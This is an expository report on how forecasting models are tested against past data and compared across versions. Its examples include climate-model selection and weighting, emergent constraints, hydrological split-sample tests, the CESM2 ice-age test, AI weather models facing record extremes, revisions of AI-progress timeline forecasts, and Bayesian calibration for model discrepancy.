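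They first compared each model's average temperature for 1900–1919 with observations, then averaged the models that matched best to forecast 1920–1939. They moved both periods forward by a year, ranked the models again and repeated the test until the second period reached 1999. They tried groups of one to 16 models, and compared each selected group's error with that of all 17 models averaged together and with the typical error of every possible group of the same size (24,310 groups for a size of eight).

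For global temperature, the groups selected for past accuracy had larger errors than the typical group of the same size. The average of all 17 models was nearly as accurate as the best possible group, which nobody could have identified beforehand. With 30-year periods, the most accurate selected group contained 12 models and had an error of 0.03 °C, the same as all 17. In Siberia, groups of two to five models were slightly more accurate than the full set on average, but they had smaller errors in only 62% of the test periods. In Europe, selecting models made the forecasts worse.

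A model's rank in one period was almost useless for predicting its rank in the next. On average, 62% of the top eight models in one 20-year period had dropped out of the top eight by the next. The figure was 59% with 30-year periods and 46% with 10-year periods. A random reshuffle would remove 53%, because nine of the 17 places are outside the top eight.

Reifen and Toumi suggest that different feedbacks dominate at different times. Models that simulate sea ice well would be most accurate when changes in sea ice strongly affect temperature, and models that simulate the tropical Pacific well would be most accurate when El Niño matters more. They call this speculation and did not test it.

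Luck probably also played a part. The full set's error for 20-year averages was only about 0.05 °C. If temperatures vary independently from year to year with a standard deviation of 0.1 °C, in the model and in reality, chance alone produces a typical gap of about 0.03 °C between their 20-year averages, which is enough to move a model several places in the ranking. Reifen and Toumi also measured all temperatures relative to the 1961–1990 average. This makes every model's average for those 30 years match the observed one, leaving less difference between the models to rank them by.

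The test has other limits. A century contains only five separate 20-year periods, so the many overlapping tests amount to about four independent ones. The forecasts for the second period were also hindcasts, run after the period had ended. Five of the models left out changes in the sun, volcanic eruptions or both, although excluding those five made little difference. The strongest objection is that greenhouse warming was weak for much of the century, and a larger change might separate good models from bad ones more clearly, so Reifen and Toumi looked at 10-year test periods within 1980–1999. The best selected group had an error of 0.05 °C, against 0.06 °C for all 17 models, and had the smaller error in 60% of the tests.

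The study is good evidence against choosing climate models by how well they matched past average temperature, but much weaker evidence against other ways of choosing them. Reifen and Toumi say other criteria deserve investigation, and they still think good agreement with past climate builds confidence in a model.

### Weighting models by performance and independence

In *Challenges in combining projections from multiple climate models*, Knutti, Furrer and colleagues (2009) found that the average of a few good CMIP3 models matched present-day temperatures better than the average of all the models. But they had selected and scored the good models using temperatures from the same period, 1980–1999. When Reifen and Toumi scored their selected models on the next period instead, the advantage disappeared.

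Knutti and colleagues also found that a model's skill at simulating the present climate was only weakly related to how much change it predicted. Dropping the worst-fitting models may therefore do little to narrow the range of projections.

Giving every model an equal vote has a drawback too, because some models are close relatives. When Knutti and colleagues compared the errors of pairs of models, they found correlations of up to 0.9 between models from the same institution. Later weighting schemes therefore take account of both performance and independence. A common formula is

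weight of model i ∝ exp(−Dᵢ²/σ_D²) ÷ (1 + Σ exp(−Sᵢⱼ²/σ_S²))

Dᵢ is the distance between model i's output and the observations, and Sᵢⱼ is the distance between the outputs of models i and j. The sum covers all the other models. The scheme's designers choose σ_D and σ_S, which set how quickly the weights change with these distances.

Suppose that A and B are practically the same model, C is very different, and all three match the observations perfectly. Equal weighting would give A and B two-thirds of the total weight between them, while the formula gives them 25% each and C 50%. If C's distance from the observations were instead equal to σ_D, its weight would fall to 27%. At the same distance, but with a σ_D half as large, its weight would be only 2%. The result can therefore depend heavily on σ_D, which the designers choose and which isn't determined by the observations.

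Researchers can test a weighting scheme without waiting for the future by letting one model stand in for reality. They treat its simulation of the past as the observations, use it to weight the other models, and check whether the weighted forecast is closer to the stand-in's simulated future than an equal-weight forecast is. They repeat the test with each model as the stand-in. Weighting has usually improved forecasts modestly on average in these tests, although it makes the forecast worse for some stand-ins. Weighting models by real observations has tended to lower CMIP6's projections of global warming, because several of the models that project the most warming also simulated overly fast warming in recent decades.

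This kind of test can reveal that a weighting scheme is too aggressive, but it can't reveal an error that all the models share. If a test in 1985 had treated any one of the gas-phase ozone models as the real atmosphere, the others might have predicted that model's future quite well, even though none of them would have produced an ozone hole.

### Emergent constraints

Researchers can use a single observable quantity, rather than a model's overall fit, to predict a future change. They look for a quantity that is closely related to that change across a set of models, measure it in the real world, and use the relationship to estimate the change. Climate scientists call this an emergent constraint. For example, recent warming and the transient climate response have a correlation of 0.82 across CMIP6 models.

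Suppose that three models differ in how much low cloud they lose in a warm year. On some scale, the losses are 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5, and the models predict future warming of 2, 3 and 4 °C. These points lie on the line

future warming = 1 + 2 × cloud loss

If satellites measure a cloud loss of 1.2, the line gives 3.4 °C of warming. This uses the past more selectively than a general ranking does, because it relies only on a feature relevant to the forecast.

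But the line describes the models, and the real climate may not lie on it. Suppose all three models leave out thawing permafrost, which will add 0.8 °C in future but has no effect on cloud loss today. The real warming will then be 4.2 °C. The three models still fit the line perfectly, so the calculation would not reveal the error, and adding more models with the same omission would make the estimate look more secure.

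A correlation can also be a coincidence. A researcher who tests 100 unrelated observable quantities should expect about five to pass the usual 5% test for a correlation. A constraint is more believable when there is a physical reason for the relationship and when it also holds in models that were not used to find it.

### Two models of North Atlantic winters

The North Atlantic Oscillation (NAO) is a see-saw in air pressure between the Azores and Iceland that controls the strength of the prevailing winds. When the pressure difference is large in winter, northern Europe tends to be mild, wet and stormy.

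*External forcing of the North Atlantic Oscillation*, a set of UK Met Office slides by Smith, Dunstone and colleagues, compares climate models with the observed NAO, using 31-year averages. In these preliminary results, the Japanese model MIROC6 has a correlation of 0.75 with the observations and the British model UKESM1 has one of 0.62, both statistically significant. Yet under the same moderate emissions scenario, MIROC6 projects no trend in the NAO and UKESM1 projects a decline. A planner would therefore expect little change in winter storms based on MIROC6, but calmer winters based on UKESM1.

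Matching the past in this way is easier than it looks, because even 150 years contain fewer than five separate 31-year averages. Correlation also measures only the timing of a model's ups and downs, not their size. Doug Smith gives an example in *The need to account for model error in prediction, projection and attribution*, from forecasts for two to nine years ahead. The average of a very large ensemble had a correlation of 0.79 with the observed NAO, but the predictable signal in the models was about ten times too weak.

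Models can respond in opposite directions to the same inputs. When the only inputs were volcanic eruptions and changes in the sun, the North Atlantic Oscillation (NAO) had a correlation with observations of 0.67 in the Canadian model CanESM5 and −0.48 in the French model CNRM-CM6-1.

Doug Smith traces part of this difference to water vapour. When the planet gains energy, the lower atmosphere warms, and the distribution of water vapour affects how far from the equator the strongest warming extends. The jet stream, a band of fast westerly wind, shifts towards the pole if the strongest warming extends past it, and towards the equator if the warming stops short of it.

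The position of the moist air relative to the jet therefore provides an emergent constraint. It had a correlation of 0.62 with the jet's shift across 16 models with only natural forcings. Smith and colleagues then tested it on 25 models that also included human influences and found a correlation of 0.44. They gave high weights to models with realistic water vapour and negative weights to models that shifted the jet the wrong way. The weighted average followed the observed NAO closely, whereas the ordinary average had almost no relation to it.

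The study was published in 2025. According to the University of Exeter, it projects that very high greenhouse-gas concentrations would raise the North Atlantic Oscillation to unprecedented levels by the end of the century, bringing more floods and storm damage to northern Europe. The researchers say cutting emissions could avoid this.

The physical explanation and the second set of simulations make a coincidence less likely, although many of the same models probably appear in both sets. But a correlation of 0.44 accounts for only about a fifth of the variation between the models. Most models also put the moist air too close to the equator. In the simulations with natural forcings, the real jet's response, as estimated in the slides, is beyond that of any model, so the researchers have to extend the line beyond the range of the models used to fit it.

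Weighting can't correct the weak signal either, because the models share that error. The researchers therefore multiply their result by about four. This assumes the models will underestimate the response to future greenhouse gases by the same factor as they underestimate past variations. The study gives flood planners a good reason to consider stormier winters, but it supports the direction of the change better than its size.

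### Calibrating on wet years and testing on dry ones

Hydrologists have a more demanding way to test models against past data. Klemeš (1986), in *Operational testing of hydrological simulation models*, proposed that a test should be as difficult as the model's task. In his differential split-sample test, the modeller calibrates and tests the model on contrasting parts of the record. To predict how much water a river will carry in a drier climate, for example, the modeller might calibrate on wet years and test on dry ones.

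Coron, Andréassian and colleagues (2012), in *Crash testing hydrological models in contrasted climate conditions*, applied an extended version of Klemeš's test to 216 catchments (areas of land that drain into a river) in south-east Australia, using three models with four to seven adjustable parameters. They calibrated each model on every 10-year period in the record, mostly between 1974 and 2006, and tested each calibration on every other period that didn't overlap with it. Klemeš's test requires the modeller to guess beforehand which change in climate will matter, but the extended version let Coron and colleagues run all the tests first and then look for what the failures had in common.

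Models calibrated in a period with more rainfall overestimated the river's flow in a drier one, and models calibrated in a drier period underestimated it in a wetter one. The models' overall accuracy showed no such relationship with changes in air temperature or in potential evaporation, the amount of water that would evaporate if the supply were unlimited. The three models gave similar results.

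A crude model shows how such a bias can arise. In the median catchment in the study, only 15% of the rain reached the river, and most of the rest evaporated. Suppose 900 mm of rain falls a year in the wet period and 135 mm of it reaches the river. The modeller concludes that 15% of rain always becomes river flow. In the dry period, rainfall drops to 800 mm, so the model predicts 120 mm of river flow. But plants and soil still need water, so evaporation falls only from 765 to 710 mm, and just 90 mm reaches the river. The forecast is a third too high, although the model was exactly right in the wet period. Coron and colleagues' more sophisticated models, which track water in two or four stores, were still biased in the same direction.

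Failing the test doesn't prove that a model's structure is wrong. Calibration on wet years picks the parameters that work best in those years, and may pass over others that would work tolerably well in both wet and dry years. A later search for such parameters, using five models in 86 Australian catchments, showed that the standard test often missed promising parameter sets. Modellers can only be confident of structural error after searching for parameters that work in both climates and finding none.

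Some hydrologists avoid the problem by calibrating on the part of the record that most resembles the future they expect. This is sensible if the future stays within the range of the record, though it discards information from the other years. Klemeš regarded passing every test as necessary for a model to be adequate, but not sufficient. A model that passes a test with 10% less rain could still fail with 30% less.

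### A climate model in the last ice age

About 21,000 years ago, ice sheets covered much of North America and northern Europe, and the air contained only about 190 parts per million of carbon dioxide. Climate modellers can use this period to test a model under a much larger change than any in the thermometer record.

NCAR's climate model CESM2 reproduces twentieth-century warming well and matches many present-day observations better than its predecessor. But NCAR's *CESM2 Last Glacial Maximum Simulation* reports that the model simulates the peak of the last ice age as more than 11 °C colder than the pre-industrial climate. Evidence from ocean sediments indicates a cooling of about 5.6 °C, with a 95% range of 4.4 to 6.8 °C.

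Zhu, Otto-Bliesner and colleagues (2021), in *Assessment of Equilibrium Climate Sensitivity of the Community Earth System Model*, trace the excess cooling to how the model's clouds change how much sunlight the planet reflects. They conclude that CESM2's climate sensitivity of more than 5 °C is too high to be compatible with the ice age. CESM2 and other models with similarly high sensitivity therefore probably project too much future warming.

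The model may be another that fits the twentieth century because its greenhouse warming and aerosol cooling are both too strong and offset each other. The modellers used pre-industrial aerosol emissions for the ice-age run, so a change in human pollution couldn't offset an exaggerated response there.

The modellers then looked for the fault in the cloud calculations. They removed an inappropriate limit on the number of ice crystals in clouds and cut the time step for part of the cloud calculation from 600 seconds to 75. They made these changes in a coarser version of CESM2 and ran each ice-age simulation for 100 years, without retuning any parameters.

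| Version | Ice-age cooling (°C) | Climate sensitivity (°C) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original clouds | 9.0 | 6.1 |
| Ice-crystal limit removed | 6.9 | 5.0 |
| Shorter time step | 8.2 | 4.8 |
| Both changes | 6.4 | 4.0 |

With both changes, the simulated ice age was within the range of the sediment evidence. A new version of the model that included them also simulated the twentieth century's warming well. The thermometer record was therefore a poor guide to whether the sensitivity should be about 4 °C or more than 5 °C, a difference that matters greatly for the climate in 2100.

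Clouds may respond differently to cooling and to warming, so a model's error in simulating an ice age may not carry over to a warmer future. This is less of a concern for CESM2 because the model also exaggerates temperature changes in two warm periods, about 3 million and 50 million years ago. Estimates of ancient temperatures have their own errors, but a cooling of 11 °C is far outside the range consistent with the sediment evidence.

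### Forecasting storms that were missing from the training data

Modellers can withhold selected data from a machine-learned model, though they can't remove the ice age from the Earth's history. Such a model is a neural network that contains no equations from physics. A computer adjusts the network's many parameters until it can predict the state of the atmosphere a few hours ahead from an earlier state.

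Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, trained the weather model FourCastNet on different selections of data from 1979 to 2015. From one selection they removed every moment when air pressure anywhere in the tropics was below 988 hectopascals. Stronger tropical cyclones have lower pressure at their centres, so this removed roughly all storms of Categories 3 to 5. It also removed a quarter of the data, so for comparison they made another selection of the same size that kept all the strong storms. They trained five copies of the model on each of five selections, 25 in all, and tested them on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

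| Left out of the training data | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | Fairly accurate, but somewhat too weak |
| A quarter of the data, but no strong storms | About as good as with all the data |
| Strong storms everywhere | Much too weak |
| Strong storms in one ocean basin | Some skill in that basin |

When trained without strong storms, the model could forecast the first day or so of a storm's growth. The simulated storm almost stopped growing as its pressure approached 988 hPa, and the pressure barely fell below 980 hPa, whereas a Category 5 storm in the data has a pressure below 970 hPa. When Sun and colleagues started the forecast from a storm that was already strong, the model predicted that it would weaken.

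Ranking the versions by their usual scores on ordinary weather would not have revealed this. All the versions forecast global weather, tropical weather and the strength of Category 1 and 2 storms about equally well. The version without strong storms also forecast the paths of the Category 5 storms about as well as the others.

The failure isn't structural error as this report defines it. The network had the same design in every version, and training on the full data gave it parameter values that produced Category 5 storms. The reduced data didn't determine those values, much as early counts of a growing population don't determine its ceiling. The practical result is still the same as with structural error for a forecaster who has no record of a strong storm.

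Leaving out strong storms in only the western Pacific or the North Atlantic did less harm, because the model could learn from similar storms in other oceans. Deep low-pressure systems outside the tropics didn't help. Their pressure can be just as low, but they get their energy differently and their winds relate differently to pressure.

The experiment used one fairly old model and one type of extreme weather. In *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026) examined newer models' forecasts of the storm that flooded Dubai in April 2024. Rainfall around the city peaked at 60 mm in 12 hours, compared with a maximum of 33 mm there in the training data. Five days ahead, the models GraphCast and AIFS predicted more than 50 mm, but FuXi predicted less than 33 mm. The training data included similar storms elsewhere with at least as much rain, and Sun and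 colleagues think GraphCast and AIFS learned from those. They found no evidence that the models had extrapolated from weaker storms.

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, found a similar weakness in a much larger sample. For 2020, they collected more than 160,000 local heat records and tens of thousands of cold and wind records. Most of the machine-learned models forecast ordinary temperatures better than the leading European physics-based model, but the physics-based model had smaller errors on the records at almost every forecast range. The machine-learned models' errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the old record was broken, as if their forecasts had a soft cap. Many of the heat records came from the same heatwaves, so they aren't independent, but the results for 2018 were similar.

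Physics-based models don't have this cap because their equations still apply when the weather is more extreme than before. That helps only if the equations include the processes that matter, as the ozone models showed.

Newer machine-learned models have narrowed the gap for cyclones. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, found that one of them, FGN, forecast a storm's position better than the main European physics-based ensemble for about 90% of 41 storms in 2025. FGN still tended to underestimate the strongest winds, while the physics-based ensemble came closer. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* describes WeatherNext Cyclones, a model trained on a worldwide database of past cyclones as well as general weather data. For storms from 2023 to 2025, it forecast path, strength and size an average of at least a day further ahead than leading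 operational models could with the same accuracy.

These results show that machine-learned models can forecast cyclone strength well, but not whether they could forecast a storm stronger than any in their training data, because nobody withheld the strongest storms from training. Testing this would require retraining the model from scratch without those storms. For FourCastNet, each of the 25 versions took about a week to train on four processors, and newer models need much more computation.

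## How are successive versions of a model compared?

Modellers have usually replaced a model by the time anyone can score its long-range forecasts. In January 2021 RealClimate compared the latest temperature records with forecasts the CMIP3 climate models had made from about 2000 onwards, and called the forecasts "astoundingly on point". By then the modelling centres had moved on to CMIP5 and CMIP6 (there was no CMIP4). The CMIP6 projections were still too new to score, so the twenty years of good forecasts came from models two generations old.

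A model's record applies to a particular set of equations and parameter values, and changing either can change the forecast. A new version can be credited with an old version's success only as far as someone can show that the changes don't affect the quantity in question. A bad record doesn't carry over automatically either. Schneider's 1981 recalculation with Thompson, for example, removed most of the error in Rasool and Schneider's 1971 projection. RealClimate adds that even the CMIP3 success must be partly due to luck, because nobody had chosen the models' forcings and sensitivities to cover the real range of uncertainty.

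Developers can compare a new version with past observations, but they already know what happened. Suppose a group builds ten candidate versions, rejects nine because they miss the observed warming, and releases the tenth. The observed warming was useful evidence for rejecting the nine, but the released version's match with it isn't a further test, because the group wouldn't have released a version that failed to match.

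### Changing one thing at a time

To find out how a revision changed a model's results, a modeller has to run both versions on the same inputs. The Livermore ozone group did this by fixing CFC emissions at the 1974 rate, so changes in its estimates could only have come from changes to the model. If the emissions scenario changes along with the model, the modeller needs four runs, one for each combination of version and scenario.

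Most revisions contain many changes, so the modeller has to switch them on separately to measure the effect of each. Zhu and colleagues did this with their two changes to the clouds in CESM2. Removing the limit on ice crystals lowered the model's climate sensitivity by 1.1 °C, and shortening the time step lowered it by 1.3 °C. Together they lowered it by 2.1 °C, less than the sum of 2.4 °C, so each had less effect once the other was in place.

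The contribution of each change therefore has no single correct value. A modeller who removed the limit first would attribute 1.1 °C to it and 1.0 °C to the time step. In the opposite order, the time step would account for 1.3 °C and the limit for only 0.8 °C. Running every combination shows how the split varies with the order, but while two changes need only four runs, ten would need 1,024. With a slow model, the practical choice is to add the changes one at a time and state that the split depends partly on the order.

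A comparison of accuracy also needs data that neither version's developers had seen. If they finished the first version in 2000 and the second in 2015, the observations from 2001 to 2015 are a test of the first version but a hindcast for the second. The second version may fit those years better only because its developers had already seen the observations. Observations after 2015 test both versions, if someone kept the first version's forecasts or can still run it.

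People don't always keep earlier versions of a model. For years RealClimate could follow Hansen's 1988 projections only as far as 2019, using numbers taken from a figure in the original paper. Fuller results then turned up in an archive at NCAR. They extend Scenario B to 2030 and Scenario A to 2060, so scientists can keep scoring a 1980s model alongside its successors.

Small differences in method can also be mistaken for differences between model generations. RealClimate estimates that systematic errors in the CMIP5 forcings affected the comparison with observations by roughly 0.1 °C. Comparing simulated air temperatures with records that use water temperatures at sea added roughly 0.05 °C. These effects are independent and additive, so CMIP5 could appear to be off by about 0.15 °C even if the models respond correctly to forcing.

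### One score for a whole climate model

A climate model produces temperature, rain, wind, cloud and much else, and a new version may improve some of these and spoil others. A performance index combines them into one number. One way to build it begins with an error for each variable:

E = average over the globe of (simulated − observed)² ÷ natural variance

The natural variance measures how much the variable changes from year to year at each place. Dividing by it makes an error of 1 °C count for more in the tropics, where temperatures are steady, than in Siberia. The index is then

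index = average over all variables of (E for this model ÷ average E for a reference group of models)

The second division puts temperature and rainfall on the same scale. A model with typical errors scores about 1, and a lower score is better.

Suppose the reference group's average errors are 4 for temperature and 10 for rainfall, and the old version has the same errors, so it scores 1. The new version has errors of 2 and 12, so it scores (0.5 + 1.2)/2 = 0.85. The index has improved by 15%, but a hydrologist using the model for rainfall would be better off with the old version.

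The reference group also has to stay the same. If each generation served as its own reference, its average score would always be 1, and the index couldn't show progress.

Even a large improvement in such an index is weak evidence of a better forecast, because the index measures only how well a model simulates the present. CESM2 simulated the present better than its predecessor in many respects but still failed the ice-age test.

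Concern extended beyond CESM2. RealClimate described the spread of climate sensitivity across the CMIP6 models as excessive, and argued that official projections would have to weight the models to screen out sensitivities that other evidence excludes. The usual alternative, a plain average, depends heavily on which models are included. For example, four models with sensitivities of 2.5, 3.0, 3.5 and 5.5 °C average 3.6 °C, but without the last one they average 3.0 °C. RealClimate calls CMIP an ensemble of opportunity, meaning that it consists of whichever models the centres have available. Its average can therefore rise from one generation to the next because a few centres changed how their models represent clouds, even if scientists have learned nothing new about the real climate.

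Screening may discard a model that warms too fast but is still good at simulating where rain falls in a warmer world. A user who needs that information could keep the model and compare all the models at the same amount of warming, say 2 °C, instead of in the same year. This removes the error in how fast each model warms. It works badly for sea level, because oceans and ice sheets respond slowly and their state at 2 °C depends on how long the warming took.

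### Agreement between relatives

People become more confident in a forecast when a new version of a model repeats it or when several centres' models agree on it. How much more confident they should be depends on whether the models could have made the same mistake. A new version usually keeps much of the old one's code, so any error in the shared code affects both.

If n models have errors of equal size, and the correlation between any two of them is ρ, then averaging them reduces the error only as much as averaging this number of independent models would:

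effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Ten models with a correlation of 0.9, the highest Knutti and colleagues found within one institution, are equivalent to 1.1 independent models. At a correlation of 0.5, ten models are equivalent to 1.8 independent ones, and a thousand are equivalent to slightly less than two.

Ideally, forecasters would know in advance how closely two models are related and discount their agreement accordingly. In *Model error in weather and climate forecasting*, a 2003 paper for the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), Allen, Kettleborough and Stainforth argue that nobody can do this from the models' structure, except in trivial cases. One version might alter ten parameters slightly while another replaces the whole cloud scheme, and there is no agreed scale for judging which differs more from the original. Nor can anyone draw a representative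 sample from "all possible models", because the distances between models in that set are undefined.

Researchers can compare the models' outputs instead, as they do when they use the formula that weights models by performance and independence. But two models may have similar outputs because they share code or because both are right. Allen and colleagues also warn that researchers may use the same observations twice, once to judge how similar the models are and once to judge how good they are, and so greatly underestimate the uncertainty.

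### Should the next generation change the forecast?

Modellers generally expect a better model to give a different forecast, since otherwise there would seem to be little point in building it. Allen and colleagues conclude that if the next generation of models changes the forecast, there is little reason to believe the generation after it won't change the forecast again. They recall that climate forecasters were once told to trust only models that ran without flux adjustments, which are artificial corrections to the exchange of heat and water between the ocean and the air. By the time Allen and colleagues wrote, the demand was for models with fine enough resolution to simulate ocean eddies.

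Allen and colleagues propose looking for results that have stopped changing from one model version to the next. Their example is the ratio of the warming over the past 50 years to the warming projected for the next 50 under a given emissions scenario. Models disagree about both amounts, but Allen and colleagues report that the overall shape of the warming had changed remarkably little as models developed.

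Suppose one model simulates 0.5 °C of past warming and 1.0 °C of future warming, and another simulates 0.8 °C and 1.6 °C. In both, future warming is twice past warming. If the observed past warming is 0.6 °C, the forecast is therefore 1.2 °C with either model. Allen and colleagues hope that such a result depends on the observations and on constraints that every properly built model satisfies, such as the conservation of energy, rather than on the developers' choices. They call such forecasts "stable inferences from data".

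This is a sensible aim for a forecast that people can't test repeatedly. Checking many variables against a single outcome doesn't help much, because a model that warms too slowly up to 2020 will probably also get later warming wrong, and much that depends on it.

But a result can also stay the same because every version leaves out the same thing, as happened with the ozone estimates in the early 1980s. Stability is reassuring only if modellers have tried changes that could have altered the result. It also helps to have a physical reason, such as energy conservation, why those changes didn't alter it.

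The warming ratio has a physical basis, but it holds only under certain conditions. Two models can give similar results for the past and still have different ratios, because differences in feedbacks affect later warming more than they affect the warming so far. The ratio is most likely to hold when aerosols and greenhouse gases keep changing in roughly the same proportion.

### Revisions to a forecast of AI progress

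The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has repeatedly revised its simulation of AI progress since April 2025, and its forecast dates have moved by years in both directions. The first version accompanied *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid progress towards superintelligence, and forecast when a company would have a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any programming task the company's best engineer can, but much faster and more cheaply.

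The simulation relied on measurements by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR estimates a system's time horizon, which is how long a person would need to do the tasks that the system can complete at a given success rate. The simulation extrapolated the growth of this horizon until the horizon reached a level that the forecasters judged sufficient for a superhuman coder. It also allowed for AI speeding up AI research along the way.

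With median settings, the April 2025 version gave January 2027 if the horizon grew faster than exponentially, and September 2028 if it grew exponentially. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), published that December, gave December 2031. The group divided the five years between January 2027 and December 2031 roughly as follows.

| Change | Kind of change | Delay |
| --- | --- | --- |
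| AI speeds up research less before the milestone | structure, and a bug | 2 years |
| Experiments need computing power as well as labour | structure | 1 year |
| Slower growth in computing power and staff | inputs | 1 year |
| New estimates, mostly of how the time horizon grows | parameters | 1 year |

About three of the five years came from changes to the equations and the code. The April version had implicitly assumed that software improvements don't get harder to find, and the bug exaggerated how much AI would speed up research in the years before the milestone. New evidence about AI progress, in the form of slower growth in METR's measurements, accounted for only 0.6 of a year. As with CESM2's clouds, the split may depend on the order in which the changes are made.

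The forecasters also adjust the model's dates by judgement. Eli Lifland moved the December version's date for full automation of coding from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes and possible shortages of data.

Several newspapers then wrongly compared 2027, the year the group had considered most likely, with medians from the new forecasts, an error the AI Futures Project criticizes in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026). Daniel Kokotajlo's own median for AI that at least matches top experts at virtually every cognitive task had moved from 2028 to December 2030.

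### The assumed growth curve

Changing one assumption could move the forecast dates as much as all the December changes together. With Kokotajlo's settings, replacing the faster-than-exponential curve with an exponential one delayed the forecast date for the automation of coding by five years, to 2034.

Each doubling of the time horizon takes the same amount of time on an exponential curve, but less time than the last on a superexponential one. If the first doubling takes five months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, n doublings take 50 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months.

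| Doublings needed | Exponential | Superexponential |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 15 months | 14 months |
| 10 | 50 months | 33 months |
| 20 | 100 months | 44 months |
| 30 | 150 months | 48 months |

After three doublings the curves are only about six weeks apart, a gap that would be hard to detect in noisy measurements. Yet the second curve reaches any threshold, however high, within 50 months. The modeller's choice of curve can therefore matter far more than the data meant to inform it.

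In 2025, the blogger titotal criticized the April version in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*. According to *The practical value of flawed models*, much of the critique concerned the lack of justification for the superexponential curve. One of the model's authors had given such growth a 45% chance. The AI Futures Project defends it by arguing that AI will eventually outperform people at tasks of every length, so the measured horizon must at some point go to infinity. This is a fair reason to expect the curve to bend upwards eventually, but it doesn't show when, and an exponential curve might fit well until shortly before then.

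The group's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* acknowledges that some of titotal's points helped in developing the new version. By August 2026, the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* conceded that disagreement about the curve "can lead to vastly different predictions".

### The 2026 versions

In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in April, Kokotajlo's date for automated coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. The forecasting model's structure hadn't changed. Kokotajlo cut the estimated doubling time of the horizon from 5.5 months to four because of new METR data. He also lowered the horizon needed for automated coding from three years to one because a new AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, had impressed him.

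A simple exponential model gives a rough estimate of how much each revision mattered. Shortening the doubling time by 27% takes about a year off a wait of nearly four years. Dividing the threshold by three removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months at the new rate. So perhaps a third of Kokotajlo's shift came from lowering the threshold, which is a judgement about what the measurements mean, and the rest came from the measurements themselves.

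In the August version, by contrast, the structure changed a lot and the dates changed little. It added two other ways to estimate when AI will automate coding, one from AI companies' revenue and one from coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo put the uplift at 2 and assumed that the excess over 1 doubles every five months. Reaching an uplift of 20 then takes log₂(19) ≈ 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months.

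Kokotajlo's three methods gave almost the same date, which Kokotajlo took as a reason for somewhat more confidence. It is a weak reason, because the same person chose the settings for all three. The forecasters say they tried not to look at the results while choosing, but that they may have subconsciously leaned towards their existing views. Like models that share code, the methods are related, but through a forecaster's opinion.

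The group has also kept the original scenario and scored it. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in February that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace, or 75% when averaged over individual predictions instead of categories. By August the group's estimate was 70 to 90%.

A much larger surprise came in November, when METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because of AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, take this to mean that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their fastest set of simulations had given this speedup a probability below 4%. All of them now think AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development.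 Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously given a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029.

Lifland and colleagues got one of their new dates, February 2027, without changing the model's equations. They kept only the simulated futures that matched METR's estimate, much as the NASA group had screened its ozone runs. But a model that assigned the observed speed-up such a low probability may well be flawed, and the few runs that match could do so for the wrong reasons. Lifland and colleagues looked for the fault in both the parameters and the structure and reached no firm conclusion. They also used simpler extrapolations, which gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028.

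METR's estimate also applies to only part of the model. Lifland and colleagues give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) objects that METR measured progress in automating AI research, while the model relies on an assumption to get from there to every other field. If that step depends on collecting data outside AI research, it could take much longer, and a faster pace inside one AI company wouldn't reveal the delay.

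The new dates are closer to those of the April 2025 version than to those of the December version that corrected it. If AI takes over AI research in 2027, the April version's forecast will look more accurate than the December version's. That would still be poor evidence for the April version's equations, because the bug and the neglect of diminishing returns both made its dates earlier.

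## How can a forecast allow for structural error that nobody has identified?

Eli Lifland moved one forecast of AI progress back by about a year and a half, partly to allow for mistakes that nobody had found. Statisticians have tried to make such allowances more systematic by treating a model's error as another unknown to estimate from the data.

In 2001, Kennedy and O'Hagan, in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models*, introduced a widely used method for doing this. Ordinary calibration assumes that each observation equals the model's output at the right parameter values plus a measurement error. Kennedy and O'Hagan added another term:

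observation = model output at the best parameter values + discrepancy + measurement error

The discrepancy is the gap that would remain between model and reality even with the best parameter values and perfect instruments. It can vary with the conditions, so it is a curve and not a single number. Since nobody knows the shape of this curve, the method describes it with a Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over curves. A common version assumes that the discrepancy is zero on average, and that its values under two sets of conditions a distance d apart have a correlation of

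exp(−d² / 2ℓ²)

The length ℓ sets how quickly the discrepancy can change. If ℓ is 1, the discrepancies at two points 0.5 apart have a correlation of 0.88, so an observed discrepancy is a good guide to those nearby. At a distance of 2, the correlation is only 0.14. The next step is to find combinations of parameter values and discrepancy curves that fit the observations.

### A machine with friction

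Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan (2014), in *Learning about physical parameters*, studied the method on an example simple enough to check by hand. A machine turns effort x into work y, and the model makes work proportional to effort:

y = βx

The parameter β is the machine's efficiency, and its true value is 0.65. The real machine also loses work to friction, which the model omits:

y = 0.65x / (1 + 0.05x)

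No value of β can make a straight line fit this curve, so the model has a structural error. But β still has a physical meaning as the efficiency at very low effort, where friction hardly matters.

*Inverting an Imperfect Model* (O'Hagan, 2015) shows what happens when a modeller calibrates β and ignores the discrepancy. The margins in the table are one standard deviation.

| Number of observations | Efforts from 0.1 to 2 | Efforts from 0.1 to 4 | Efforts from 2 to 6 |
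| --- | --- | --- | --- |
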